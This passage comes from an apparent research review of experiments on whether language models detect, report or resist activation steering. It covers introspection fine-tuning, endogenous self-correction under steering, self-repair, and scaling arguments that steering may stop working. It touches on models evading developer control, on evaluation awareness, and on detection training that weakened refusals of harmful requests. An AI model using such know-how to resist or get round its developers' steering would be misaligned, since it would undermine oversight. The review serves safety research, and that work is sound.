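The circuits are still compatible, because the tasks require different routes through the network. In Lindsey's test, which was run on the larger Gemma, the vector is also present at the token where the model begins its answer, so feed-forward networks there can react to it directly. In the ten-word task, the vector is at an earlier token, and only attention can carry information about it to the answer. The experiments with stored results in Qwen need attention for the same reason. A natural guess is that attention heads bring the evidence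 forward and feed-forward features then weigh it against a default "no". Nobody has tested this, since Zou and colleagues did not study the feed-forward networks.

Both studies separate the decision to report an injection from the computation of what or where it was. Both also find that the size of a disturbance isn't enough to explain detection. In the smaller models, concepts that were easier to locate produced changes only about 1.1 to 1.2 times larger in what the gate heads read, but the heads' queries, which determine what the heads attend to, responded to these changes 1.2 to 1.8 times more strongly. Random vectors of the same length led to reports about as often as no injection. The comparison with concept vectors is somewhat unfair, because Zou and colleagues selected the concepts for good performance but not the random vectors. Still, a general detector of unusual activations should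 have reacted to at least some of the random ones.

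## Experiments that train models to detect steering

Models that haven't been trained to detect steering seldom report a steering vector unless the prompt and injection settings are favorable. To test how much direct training would change this, Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report whether a vector had been injected and which concept it represented. They also tested whether the trained models had become harder to steer.

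### The training examples

Fonseca Rivera and Africa kept each model's weights fixed and trained an adapter, small matrices that add to the effect of the original weights. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so they could compare each model with and without the training.

The vectors represent 500 concepts in 21 categories, including animals, emotions, professions and words in many languages. The researchers made them by Lindsey's method, with 152 ordinary items, such as tables and bottles, as the comparison. They injected the vector at strengths from 0.5 to 16 and asked questions like "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" or "Introspection check: Report any anomalies." The examples had this mix:

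- In half of them, the researchers injected a concept vector and the model had to name the concept.
- In a quarter, they injected one concept while the prompt suggested another.
- In an eighth, they injected a random vector as long as a concept vector, and the right answer was that there was no injected thought.
- In the last eighth, they injected nothing.

They added an equal number of ordinary instructions, 6,828 of each, so that the model would keep its usual skills.

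A random vector alters the activations as much as a concept vector does, but the researchers trained the model to deny the change. The training therefore rewards the model for recognising concepts, not for detecting every intervention.

### Detection of new concepts

The test used 121 concepts that were not in the training data. All figures are percentages of steered trials:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept named after training |
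|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

None of the trained models reported steering in the unsteered control trials. With 125 such trials per model, each model's true false-positive rate is probably below about 2.4%. But in a separate experiment on which token receives the vector, the trained Gemma raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of unsteered trials. At a 5% rate, the model would still report steering much more often in steered runs than in unsteered ones, but if steering were rare, many of its "yes" answers would be false alarms.

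The concepts were new to the trained models, but the main test question came from the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a trained model would mention steering when nobody asks. The 121 concepts are also less varied than they look, because 65 of them are the words for dog, water, sun, bread and friend in 13 languages. This repetition probably didn't inflate the results much. At α = 4, Gemma detected 93% of the abstract nouns and 94% of a group that includes Python code and chess notation, compared with about 92% of the foreign words.

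Size doesn't explain the spread between models, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suspect differences in architecture but can't say which ones. Details of the training may matter too. In their experiment on injection depth, Llama 3 8B scored 88%, compared with 43.3% at about the same depth in the main results.

The low detection rates before training came from asking a bare question, so they probably understate what the original models can detect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got many more reports from an untrained Qwen model by adding a document about introspection, and the untrained models that Zou and colleagues tested could often locate a vector. Some of the gain from training therefore probably reflects better reporting rather than better detection.

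### What the detector responds to

The trained Gemma detected 56% of injections at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2, but none at α = 0.5, although its training had included injections at that strength. The headline rates probably describe stronger injections, since even perfect detection at α = 4 and α = 8 would bring the average over the four test strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) to only 87.5%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa take the sharp rise as support for their statistical theory of detection, but the fit is only rough. In the Gaussian model, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate that catches 56% of injections at α = 1 should catch about 14% at α = 0.5 and almost all of them at α = 2. Almost any detector with a threshold would show a sharp rise, so this result is weak evidence for the theory over alternatives.

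The researchers built vectors for the same concepts with other methods, scaled them to the same length, and tested whether Gemma still detected them. Detection depended on how closely the new vector's direction matched that of the concept's contrastive vector, the kind used in training. Vectors from logistic regression had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the contrastive vectors, and Gemma detected 91% of them. Vectors from ridge regression had a similarity of 0.70, and Gemma detected 64%. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a concept's activations vary most, had a similarity of 0.29, and Gemma detected 1%. It detected no random directions.

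This is strong evidence that Gemma did not learn to detect anomalies in general, especially because it detected only 9% of the vectors produced by linear discriminant analysis. This method finds the direction that best separates a concept's activations from neutral ones relative to their ordinary variation. It therefore favours directions in which activations vary little, where an ideal detector should catch a push of a given length more easily.

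This limitation comes partly from the training, which taught the model to answer "no" to random vectors. When tested on new random vectors, Gemma denied an injection 94% of the time. Fonseca Rivera and Africa count these denials as correct because the vectors have no meaning, but they are misses under this report's definition of detection. A model trained to answer "yes" to every altered activation might behave differently.

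They warn that someone could evade a trained detector by using vectors from methods such as principal component analysis. That would only be useful if those vectors still steered the model, and they report no test of this. They also tested no method with a similarity to the training direction between 0.29 and 0.70, so it is unclear how much a working vector would have to differ from that direction to evade detection.

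Text can interfere with the detector as well. When the prompt falsely suggested a concept, Gemma still named the injected one 89% of the time. A system message about a different topic reduced correct answers to 70%. In one trial, Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected "dog" after a passage about loving cats, and the model reported no anomalies. They don't report the reverse test, a strange prompt without any vector. Without that test, they can't show that training solves the problem Singh and colleagues found in untrained models.

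In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had been altered by an injected vector. Some copies trained on concept vectors and others on random ones. All were then tested on concepts that were not in the training data, at several layers and strengths. Before training, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, located 9.6% of injections, about what guessing would achieve. Training on concept vectors raised this to 60.6%, but training on random vectors did little to help the model locate concepts, raising it to only 14.9%.

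The choice of layer made a similar difference. When Hahami and colleagues injected only at layer 3 during training, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 28.2% across the tested layers, less than half its average after training on randomly chosen layers. Larger models gained less. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 16.8% to 28.3%, although it was already perfect at its best combination of layer and strength before training.

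Hahami and colleagues also claim that the skill carries over to judging which of two sentences received the stronger injection. For the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy at the best combination of settings rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence for the claim, though a best result from a search is less convincing than an average. The task also measures location rather than detection, since the model never has to decide whether there is an injection.

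### How different vectors lead to the same report

A model trained to detect steering has to answer "I detect an injected thought" to vectors for both "bread" and "London", even though they point in different directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa studied how this happens in Gemma 2 9B by injecting vectors at layer 28 of 42. They ran the same prompt with and without a vector and subtracted the two residual streams at every later layer. At the injection layer, the difference is just the added vector. After that, it also includes the changes later layers make in response.

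The detection direction is defined as the average difference at the last layer over many training concepts. For 18 concepts not in the training data, the cosine similarity between the difference and this direction was about 0.2 at layer 28. It rose steadily to about 0.75 at the last layer, without a jump at any single layer.

In a simplified example with three numbers per token, the first represents bread, the second represents London, and the third makes the model say that it detects something. Injecting "bread" changes the numbers by (4, 0, 1), and injecting "London" changes them by (0, 4, 1). Each change has a cosine similarity of 0.24 to the third direction, (0, 0, 1). If later layers add 3.5 to the third number, the changes become (4, 0, 4.5) and (0, 4, 4.5), and both similarities rise to 0.75. Both vectors have rotated toward the third direction, but the model can still name the concept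 from the first two numbers.

Some convergence at the last layer is unavoidable, because the model is about to produce the same words in each of these runs. A stronger test is whether the rotated difference causes the report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fitted a formula that predicts the final difference from the injected vector v:

predicted difference = Av + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector, both the same for all concepts. For concepts not used to fit the formula, the predictions had a similarity of 0.85 to the actual differences, compared with 0.44 for rescaling v. The researchers then skipped the layers in between and added the predicted difference at the last layer. The probability of a detection report was 50.3%, compared with 50.2% for ordinary injection at layer 28. Adding the original vector at the last layer gave 32.6%, no higher than with no vector. The report therefore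 depends on how the later layers transform the vector.

One reported similarity, 0.31, is hard to reconcile with the rest. It comes from predicting the same fixed difference for every concept. The best such prediction is the average difference, which is how the paper defines the detection direction, so it should have scored close to 0.75. The causal test doesn't depend on this figure, but the degree of convergence is less certain than the steady rise suggests.

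The computation is not obviously concentrated in one place. Removing the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. Holding the outputs of all attention layers from 29 to 41 at their unsteered values reduced detection of three test concepts to near the unsteered level. Zou and colleagues did find small groups of heads, but those heads carry information from an earlier token, whereas in this experiment the vector is already at the last token of the prompt.

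The original Gemma also transforms injected vectors in a regular way, and a formula of the same kind predicts its final differences almost as well. But those differences point in a different direction, and adding them to the trained model does not make it report a detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirects an existing process toward reporting instead of building a new process. This would help explain why four passes through fewer than 14,000 examples were enough to train the model to report detections.

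### What the training costs

Training Gemma to detect steering lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%, from 73.9% to 51.1%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Some of the damage is reversible, because a developer can apply the adapter at reduced strength:

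W′ = W + sΔW

A developer can keep only a share, s, of the adapter's changes to the original weights. At s = 0.9, Gemma detected 100% of injections, slightly more than with the full adapter, and its scores recovered to 58.0% on MMLU and 33.2% on GSM8K. Fonseca Rivera and Africa call this a favourable compromise, but the model still solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems as before training. At s = 0.7, it scored 67.0% on MMLU and 66.5% on GSM8K and detected 77% of injections. At s = 0.5, it had regained most of its abilities but detected 43% of injections.

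A performance drop this large doesn't seem to be inevitable with this kind of training. After Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models on concept vectors at random layers, MMLU scores fell by only about 2 points in both the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. But their models learned a narrower task, and the larger one did not become very good at it.

### Detection training did not bring resistance

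Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested resistance with 150 factual questions from PopQA. They paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, made a steering vector for the wrong answer, and injected it at six strengths from 4 to 32. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model produced the intended wrong answer, averaged over the six strengths, with the best detectors first.

| Model | Increase in points | Before detection training | After detection training |
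|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 13.6 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.4 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 12.6 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.6 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

All five models gave the wrong answer more often after training. Chance could explain the small increase for Qwen 2.5 7B, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Better detectors were not consistently easier to steer. Qwen 2.5 7B detected twice as many injections as Llama 3 8B, but its wrong answers increased less. Gemma had the largest increase, and also had severe damage to its general abilities.

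Part of the difference comes from the original models' incoherent answers. At α = 32, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent under the same steering. An incoherent answer doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, so it makes a model look harder to steer. Suppose one model gives the wrong answer in 20% of trials and gibberish in 55%, so that 44% of its coherent answers are wrong. A second model that is always coherent and gives the wrong answer in 40% of trials would appear twice as easy to steer, even though steering corrupts a slightly smaller share of its coherent answers.

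The original models' lower scores are not evidence of resistance, because gibberish is also far from unsteered behaviour. The trained models probably stayed fluent because they had practised answering fluently under steering. This weakens the claim that training made them more susceptible, but it is no reason to think they resisted, since they still gave the intended wrong answer in 29% to 46% of trials.

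Two features of the design make the size of the effect more uncertain. The researchers made separate vectors for the original and trained versions of each model. The vectors had the same length, but those for the trained version may have been more effective. The researchers also report no unsteered results on PopQA, so a trained model might give more wrong answers because it had forgotten some correct ones, without being any easier to steer.

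The second test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and applied the same vector, meant to make the model comply, to the original and trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. Without steering, the original complied with 1% of the requests and the trained version with 23%. At α = 4, the rates were 2% and 34%, and at α = 32 they were 19% and 55%.

The unsteered result shows that training to detect steering weakened the model's refusals, but the results don't establish that it also made the model more sensitive to the vector. Between no steering and α = 32, compliance rose by 18 points in the original model and 32 points in the trained one. But a model that already complies with 23% of requests probably has many more that it only just refuses, so a smaller push is enough to change its answers. Measured by the odds of compliance, steering had less effect on the trained model, with a fourfold increase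 compared with about twentyfold for the original. The twentyfold figure is imprecise because the original model gave only one compliant answer without steering.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations for the lack of resistance. One is that detection and the choice of an answer follow different paths through the network. The rotated signal leads to a verbal report, but the network doesn't use it to cancel the vector's influence on other words. In the three-number example, the network adds to the third number and leaves the 4 for "bread" in place. This fits the untrained Gemma 3 circuit, which also changes the report without removing the vector. This explanation shows why training might not make a model more resistant, but not why it would make the model less resistant.

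Their other explanation is that the adapter damages what the model relies on to answer correctly and refuse harmful requests. The 22-point rise in compliance without steering is good evidence for this, and so are Gemma's losses on MMLU and GSM8K. They don't report a direct test, which would train another adapter on the same amount of data without any injected vectors. If that model became just as easy to steer, detection would not be the cause of the increase. They also don't report repeating the PopQA test with Gemma's adapter at s = 0.7, which would help because that version keeps much of its detection and loses far less of its knowledge.

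They also don't report whether the trained models detected the vectors in the resistance tests. They made the wrong-answer vectors the same way as the training vectors, so the models probably could detect many of them. The compliance vector represents a disposition instead of a topic, and a detector tuned to concept directions might miss it. The models were also given only a factual question or a request, with no instruction to check for steering or disregard it. The experiments therefore show that training a model to detect steering does not automatically make it resist, but they leave open what a model would do if it had detected the particular vector and had a reason to oppose it.

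Zou and colleagues suggest a more worrying explanation for the same result, that a steered model may comply because it noticed the steering. The model would have to choose its behaviour in response to detecting the steering, and no measurement in these experiments distinguishes such a choice from the vector's ordinary effect.

### Training with resistance as the goal

All of this training rewarded models for their reports, not for behaving normally under steering, so the negative result is not very surprising. Fonseca Rivera and Africa expect resistance would need its own training objective. A researcher could, for example, inject the vector for "London" while asking for the capital of France and train the model to answer "Paris". With enough vectors, questions and steering strengths, the model might learn a general correction.

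These experiments did not train models to resist steering, and it remains open whether such training would preserve detection or compete with it for the same layers. Successful resistance alone would not show that a model was compensating for steering, since it could learn to be less sensitive to certain directions without detecting the steering. The training could also fail to generalise, as detection did for vectors pointing away from the training directions.

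Work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, comes close to this objective. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) uses adversarial training on simulated jailbreak activations, but its goal is to prevent harmful compliance rather than to counter vectors that a developer adds on purpose. McKenzie and colleagues ran the closest existing test of training a model to recover under steering. They found that fine-tuning on synthetic examples of self-correction made a model recover more often while the vector was still active.

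## Experiments on models that recover while being steered

Models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering did not resist it, but some models recover from steering without such training. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off an answer that a steering vector has pulled off topic, starts again, and answers the question while the vector is still active. They call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR), where "endogenous" means that the recovery comes from within the model.

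In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked the model to explain how to calculate probability while steering it toward a latent for human body positions. The model first claimed that the method depends on the position of the body. It told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward with eyes closed, and count how often they feel a "zap", and gave similar instructions for sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised, and explained how to count possible outcomes. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 and the second scored 75. The second attempt also brought in Snell's law, a formula about the bending of light, so the model had recovered only partly.

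### How often models start again

The experiment used 38 questions about everyday skills and school mathematics, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. Without steering, five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answered them well, with average scores between 88 and 92. McKenzie and colleagues then added a randomly chosen latent at every token of the answer. To keep the steering off topic, they excluded the 100 latents that were most active in the model's ordinary answer to the question. Where labels were available, they also excluded the more abstract half of the latents, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. The results therefore apply to steering with concrete topics.

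Latents differ in how strongly they affect a model, so the researchers set the strength for each one separately. They looked for the strength at which the model's first attempts would average 30 out of 100. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. A response counts toward the ESR rate only if the last attempt scores higher than the first:

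ESR rate = share of responses with a restart × share of restarts that improve the answer

For Llama-3.3-70B, this rate was 3.8% (7.4% × 51%), or about 185 of 4,877 responses. It was below 1% for each of the four smaller models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. None of the models restarted in 7,892 unsteered trials.

The unsteered trials show that steering causes the restarts, but not that the model detects the vector, because the unsteered answers were on topic and the model had nothing to correct. The kind of vector doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers built vectors from the titles of random Wikipedia articles instead of latents, the ESR rate was 3.6% in 278 responses.

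Recovery also depends on steering strength. In a separate test at ten strengths, restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, where they occurred in 2.7% of responses. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering produced repetitive text from which the model seldom recovered. The peak's exact position is uncertain because each strength had only about 226 responses, so the peak represents about six restarts.

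The models differed both in size and in how many layers remained after the injection, so the results don't establish that larger models resist better. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 layers to process the vector, and Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32, which left 13. They chose layer 33 for the large model after seeing that it gave clearer examples of recovery, and they suggest that the extra layers may be the reason. They say that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

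The ESR rate doesn't count recovery that the model does not announce. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure gradual, unannounced recovery with a second judge, but it gave high scores to answers that had never gone off topic. A human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to the responses that this judge rated at least 8 for recovery, so they dropped the measure. Both the smaller models and the large one may resist steering more than their ESR rates indicate.

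### Whether the model detects the vector or reads its own words

A model may restart in reaction to the off-topic text rather than to the steering vector. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the openings of steered answers that had gone off topic, as the start of its answer. The copy restarted in 7.0% of trials when the opening was 500 characters long, and in 11% to 14% when it was longer. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of trials on the same questions.

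The off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart. The steered model may not rely only on the text, but it could restart without detecting the vector. The unsteered copy's restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% for the steered model.

It is less clear that steering makes restarts rarer. The researchers needed long stretches of off-topic text, so they selected questions on which the model had not restarted early, and this selection lowers the steered rate. In the main experiment, the steered rate was 7.4%. The unsteered copy restarted about that often after a short opening and somewhat more often after a long one.

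A second control concerns what happens after the restart. The vector is still pushing the model toward body positions at every token, yet the model often keeps writing about probability. Perhaps the recent sentences about probability are enough to keep it on topic. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text for each of 447 ESR episodes and scored their relevance on a separate scale:

| Steered text | Average score |
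|---|---|
| A new answer with nothing written in advance | 8.7 |
| A continuation of on-topic text written by the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The text that the model originally wrote after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic text raised the score by 21.8 points, while text after the model's own restart scored 45.8 points higher than a new answer. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. They offer three possible explanations for the rest, of which only the third would clearly be compensation. The words of the correction may guide the model better than ordinary on-topic text does, correcting may activate other mechanisms in the network, or the model may use the steering itself to identify which direction to suppress.

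A simpler explanation may be how the episodes were selected. The researchers define an ESR episode as one in which the restart improved the answer. If they applied that definition here, the third row contains only successful restarts, while the second also includes failures. About half of restarts under steering fail. If those failures scored 8.7, like a new steered answer, the average over all restarts would be about 32, almost the same as the 30.4 for matched text. Failed restarts may score higher than that, so this calculation doesn't show that selection accounts for all of the remaining half. But to establish a special kind of resistance, someone would need to rerun the steered model many times from the moment of the restart and score every continuation.

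### Instructions, latents and fine-tuning

McKenzie and colleagues instructed the model, in a sentence added to each question, to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Restarts by Llama-3.3-70B rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses, and its ESR rate rose to 14.8%. The instruction didn't make the model drift less or recover better when it restarted. Its first attempts were about as bad as before, and about half of its restarts still failed.

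Other versions of the instruction included a warning that a latent was steering the model, along with the latent's label. These also helped, but less than the request to watch for going off topic. This is some evidence against compensation, because a model that could cancel a vector after identifying its concept should have benefited most from being given the label. However, the labels are sometimes wrong, and a label doesn't specify which direction the network would need to subtract.

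The researchers also looked for parts of the network that contribute to restarts. They paired each question with either its own unsteered answer or the answer to a different question, and searched for latents whose activity differed between the two. This gave 26 latents. They then steered the model as before while holding those latents at zero:

| Condition (Llama-3.3-70B, steered) | Responses with a restart | ESR rate |
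|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Instruction to watch for going off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 selected latents held at zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents held at zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Removing random latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones didn't reduce restarts, so the selected latents do seem to contribute to self-correction. But three-quarters of the restarts remained even with the selected latents removed. In a small test on 20 new questions, successful restarts also fell, from 12 of 239 responses to between 7 and 9, depending on which latents the researchers removed.

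These latents probably respond to text that doesn't fit the question. The researchers found them without steering, by comparing answers that matched the question with answers that didn't. In steered answers that later recovered, the latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that stayed on topic, but the off-topic text alone could explain that. About half of the latents were more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones, or showed hardly any difference, and their labels include "hesitation and uncertainty markers" and "document structure and formatting tokens".

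McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples in which an assistant wanders off topic, admits the mistake and then answers correctly. They trained the model only on the text from the admission onward, so that it wouldn't learn to wander. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

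The overall effect was still large, because more attempts at the same success rate produce more recoveries. According to McKenzie and colleagues' project page, the ESR rate rose from 0.4% to 18.3%, well above that of the untrained 70-billion-parameter model. Individual restarts became no more successful, even though the training examples used the same 38 questions as the main experiment, which should have made correct answers easier to produce. A likely reason is that the model was not steered during training, so it never practised answering under steering. McKenzie and colleagues suggest training under active steering as a next step.

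### Self-repair without detection

Later layers can also undo part of a change without any sign of it in the text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from unrelated prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the correct answer than usual. Researchers call this the Hydra effect or self-repair.

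Suppose an attention layer normally adds 10 to the score of "baseball". Removing its output would lower the score by 10 if no other layer reacted. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss, so the score would fall by only about 3. Some of this compensation came from other attention layers. The rest came from late feed-forward networks that normally lower the score of the leading token, but lowered it less when the attention layer's output was removed.

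The behaviour of those feed-forward networks is a form of negative feedback. In the simplest case, if an earlier layer contributes x to a token's score, a later one contributes −kx, and the total is

x − kx = (1 − k)x

With k = 0.5, removing a contribution of 10 lowers the final score by only 5, and adding 10 by steering would raise it by 5. This feedback also operates on ordinary runs, so it resists steering without detecting it.

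McGrath and colleagues only removed contributions, so their experiment doesn't show that the same layers would oppose a vector added from outside. They also don't know why self-repair develops. An earlier theory attributed it to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but their model was trained without dropout. The researchers suggest that training may occasionally damage parts of the network and so encourage backups to develop.

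The layer-to-layer corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found are closer to what a model would need to resist steering, because they grow when an earlier layer's contribution grows. These corrections develop during pretraining. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, they were absent after 5% of the training and visible after 21%. The Gemma and OLMo models described earlier could report an injected thought only after post-training. A model might therefore partly resist steering well before it can report being steered.

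Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate meanings and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the digits "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, early candidates might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million". The network might remove part of an off-topic steering vector as it would a wrong candidate. They haven't tested this explanation, but it leads to a proposal to steer along directions that the next layer doesn't remove.

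### Whether larger models are harder to steer

A larger model usually has more layers after the injection, and so more opportunity for self-repair. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied contrastive activation addition to chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered each model toward or away from refusing harmful requests, tried every layer, and recorded the largest effect. The effect became smaller as the models became larger, following the curve

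peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest.

Nearly all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the curve then levels off above zero. This shape is poorly established because the formula has three adjustable constants and the data cover only three models, which made a close fit almost guaranteed.

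Ali and colleagues conjecture that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it, but they didn't test this. In their data, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering toward it, which they attribute to safety training that had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If the larger models started closer to that maximum than the smaller ones, they had less room to move toward refusal, which could also explain the result. The tests covered only one behaviour, and because they compared layers rather than a range of strengths, the larger models may simply have needed stronger steering.

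Other experiments don't show that steering generally weakens as models grow. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which tested Pythia models, the number of concepts that steering could influence rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. The average effect grew about 3.4 times, and both measures levelled off above 2.8 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found clear steering effects in all five of the large models it tested (24 to 72 billion parameters), and no detectable trend with size among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion. The two studies used different concepts and measures, and neither looked at refusal. Together they make it unlikely that size alone makes steering fail in the range researchers have tested.

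### The argument that the usable range will close

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that if better models recover from stronger steering but become incoherent at about the same strength as before, the range of useful strengths will shrink and eventually disappear. For example, suppose a small model changes its answer at a strength of 4 and becomes incoherent at 10. If a larger model changes its answer at 8 and becomes incoherent at 9, the useful range is much narrower. If the next model would need a strength of 12 to change its answer but becomes incoherent at 10, no strength works.

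The post includes an informal experiment on Gemma 3 models, which the author had Claude run. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector was the activations at "owl" minus those at "hawk" in a sentence calling the caracara one or the other. The experiment measured how many answers contained "owl" at each steering strength, and how many of five simple programming problems the model still solved.

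The vector made the smaller models answer "owl" while they could still write code, but the larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, gave a similar pattern in the three smaller models, and the usable range narrowed as model size increased.

One commenter argued that the method was crude and that better vectors might work on the same models. A single added vector may push a large model's activations too far from ordinary ones before the intended effect appears. Others recommended steering at more layers and testing more varied questions. One commenter used a different method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear decline in effectiveness with size. Another said that models resist steering because of self-repair.

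The author accepts much of this, conceding in replies that a specific false fact may be an especially hard target and that they may not be very good at steering. The author also suggests that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which would make a fact harder to override even if the model detected nothing. The difference between small and large models still worries the author, because all of them were steered with the same crude method. That comparison is useful, but the method could also become less suitable as models grow, for instance if larger models represent facts in more complicated ways.

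The "soon" in the title has the weakest support. It rests on an analogy with evaluation awareness, which went from a curiosity to a serious problem for testers in about a year and a half. But a model can often recognise a test from the text alone, and overriding a vector requires other abilities, so progress in one is weak evidence of how fast the other will develop. The author also points out that steering recovery already existed in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024. That recovery was rare, and text alone was enough to trigger the restarts.

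### Steering that fails because of the vector

When steering has no effect, the model may have resisted, or the vector may have been wrong. ESR partly avoids this ambiguity because the vector visibly changes the answer before the model restarts. Studies that measure only the size of the final effect don't have this advantage.

The quality of a vector can predict its effect before anyone uses it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied vectors made by contrastive activation addition. For each one they calculated

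‖v‖² / (total variance of the first set + total variance of the second set)

where v is the steering vector. If v has length 2 and each set has a total variance of 2, the ratio is 4/4, or 1. If each set has a total variance of 8, the ratio drops to 0.25, and v is a less reliable guide to the behaviour.

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how much the model's answers changed per unit of steering strength, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial data in which they had chosen the true direction. In that data, a high ratio usually meant that the method had recovered a direction close to the true one. In a related result from 36 datasets, Braun found that steering worked better, and backfired on fewer prompts, when the individual pairs of examples differed in similar directions.

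Both measures come from unsteered activations, so a model can't lower them by reacting to steering. When a vector scores badly and then fails, resistance isn't needed to explain the failure. The correlations don't prove that poor vectors cause all of these failures, and self-repair or other kinds of resistance could explain some of the remaining variation.

Steering vectors can have the opposite of the intended effect, which could look like resistance. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied vectors for attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some vectors separated examples of a behaviour from counterexamples very well, yet adding them consistently made the behaviour less common. One of the behaviours was corrigibility. Subtracting these vectors produced the intended effect. A model that resisted any steering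 should have resisted the subtraction too, so a wrong sign is a better explanation. Torop and colleagues developed a way to find these vectors in advance, and reversing them improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments.

A small part of a steering vector can also work against the rest. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change in the vector causes the output to change greatly and erratically. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these directions made up only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length. Steering with that part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. The lowest figure is hardly worse than chance, and the 100% figure was for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B.

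Azizi and colleagues then subtracted the sharp part and steered with the remainder, which worked better than the original vector in all 25 conditions where they tested longer answers. If the sharp part makes up 4% of the squared length, the remaining vector is still 98% as long and points in nearly the same direction. A model that was offsetting the original vector would presumably also offset one this similar, so these failures are better explained by how the vector was made.

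Two results suggest that larger models are harder to steer, but neither rules out this explanation. Ali and colleagues don't report how well their vectors captured refusal at each model size. The owl vector in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* came from a single pair of words, so its quality can't be judged from the variation between examples.

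## Observations of steered models outside detection experiments

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to detection, such as public demonstrations or safety tests. Nobody asks these models whether anything was injected, so any sign that they noticed must be unprompted. These conditions are closer to ordinary use of steering, but they also make most of the evidence anecdotal.

### Golden Gate Claude

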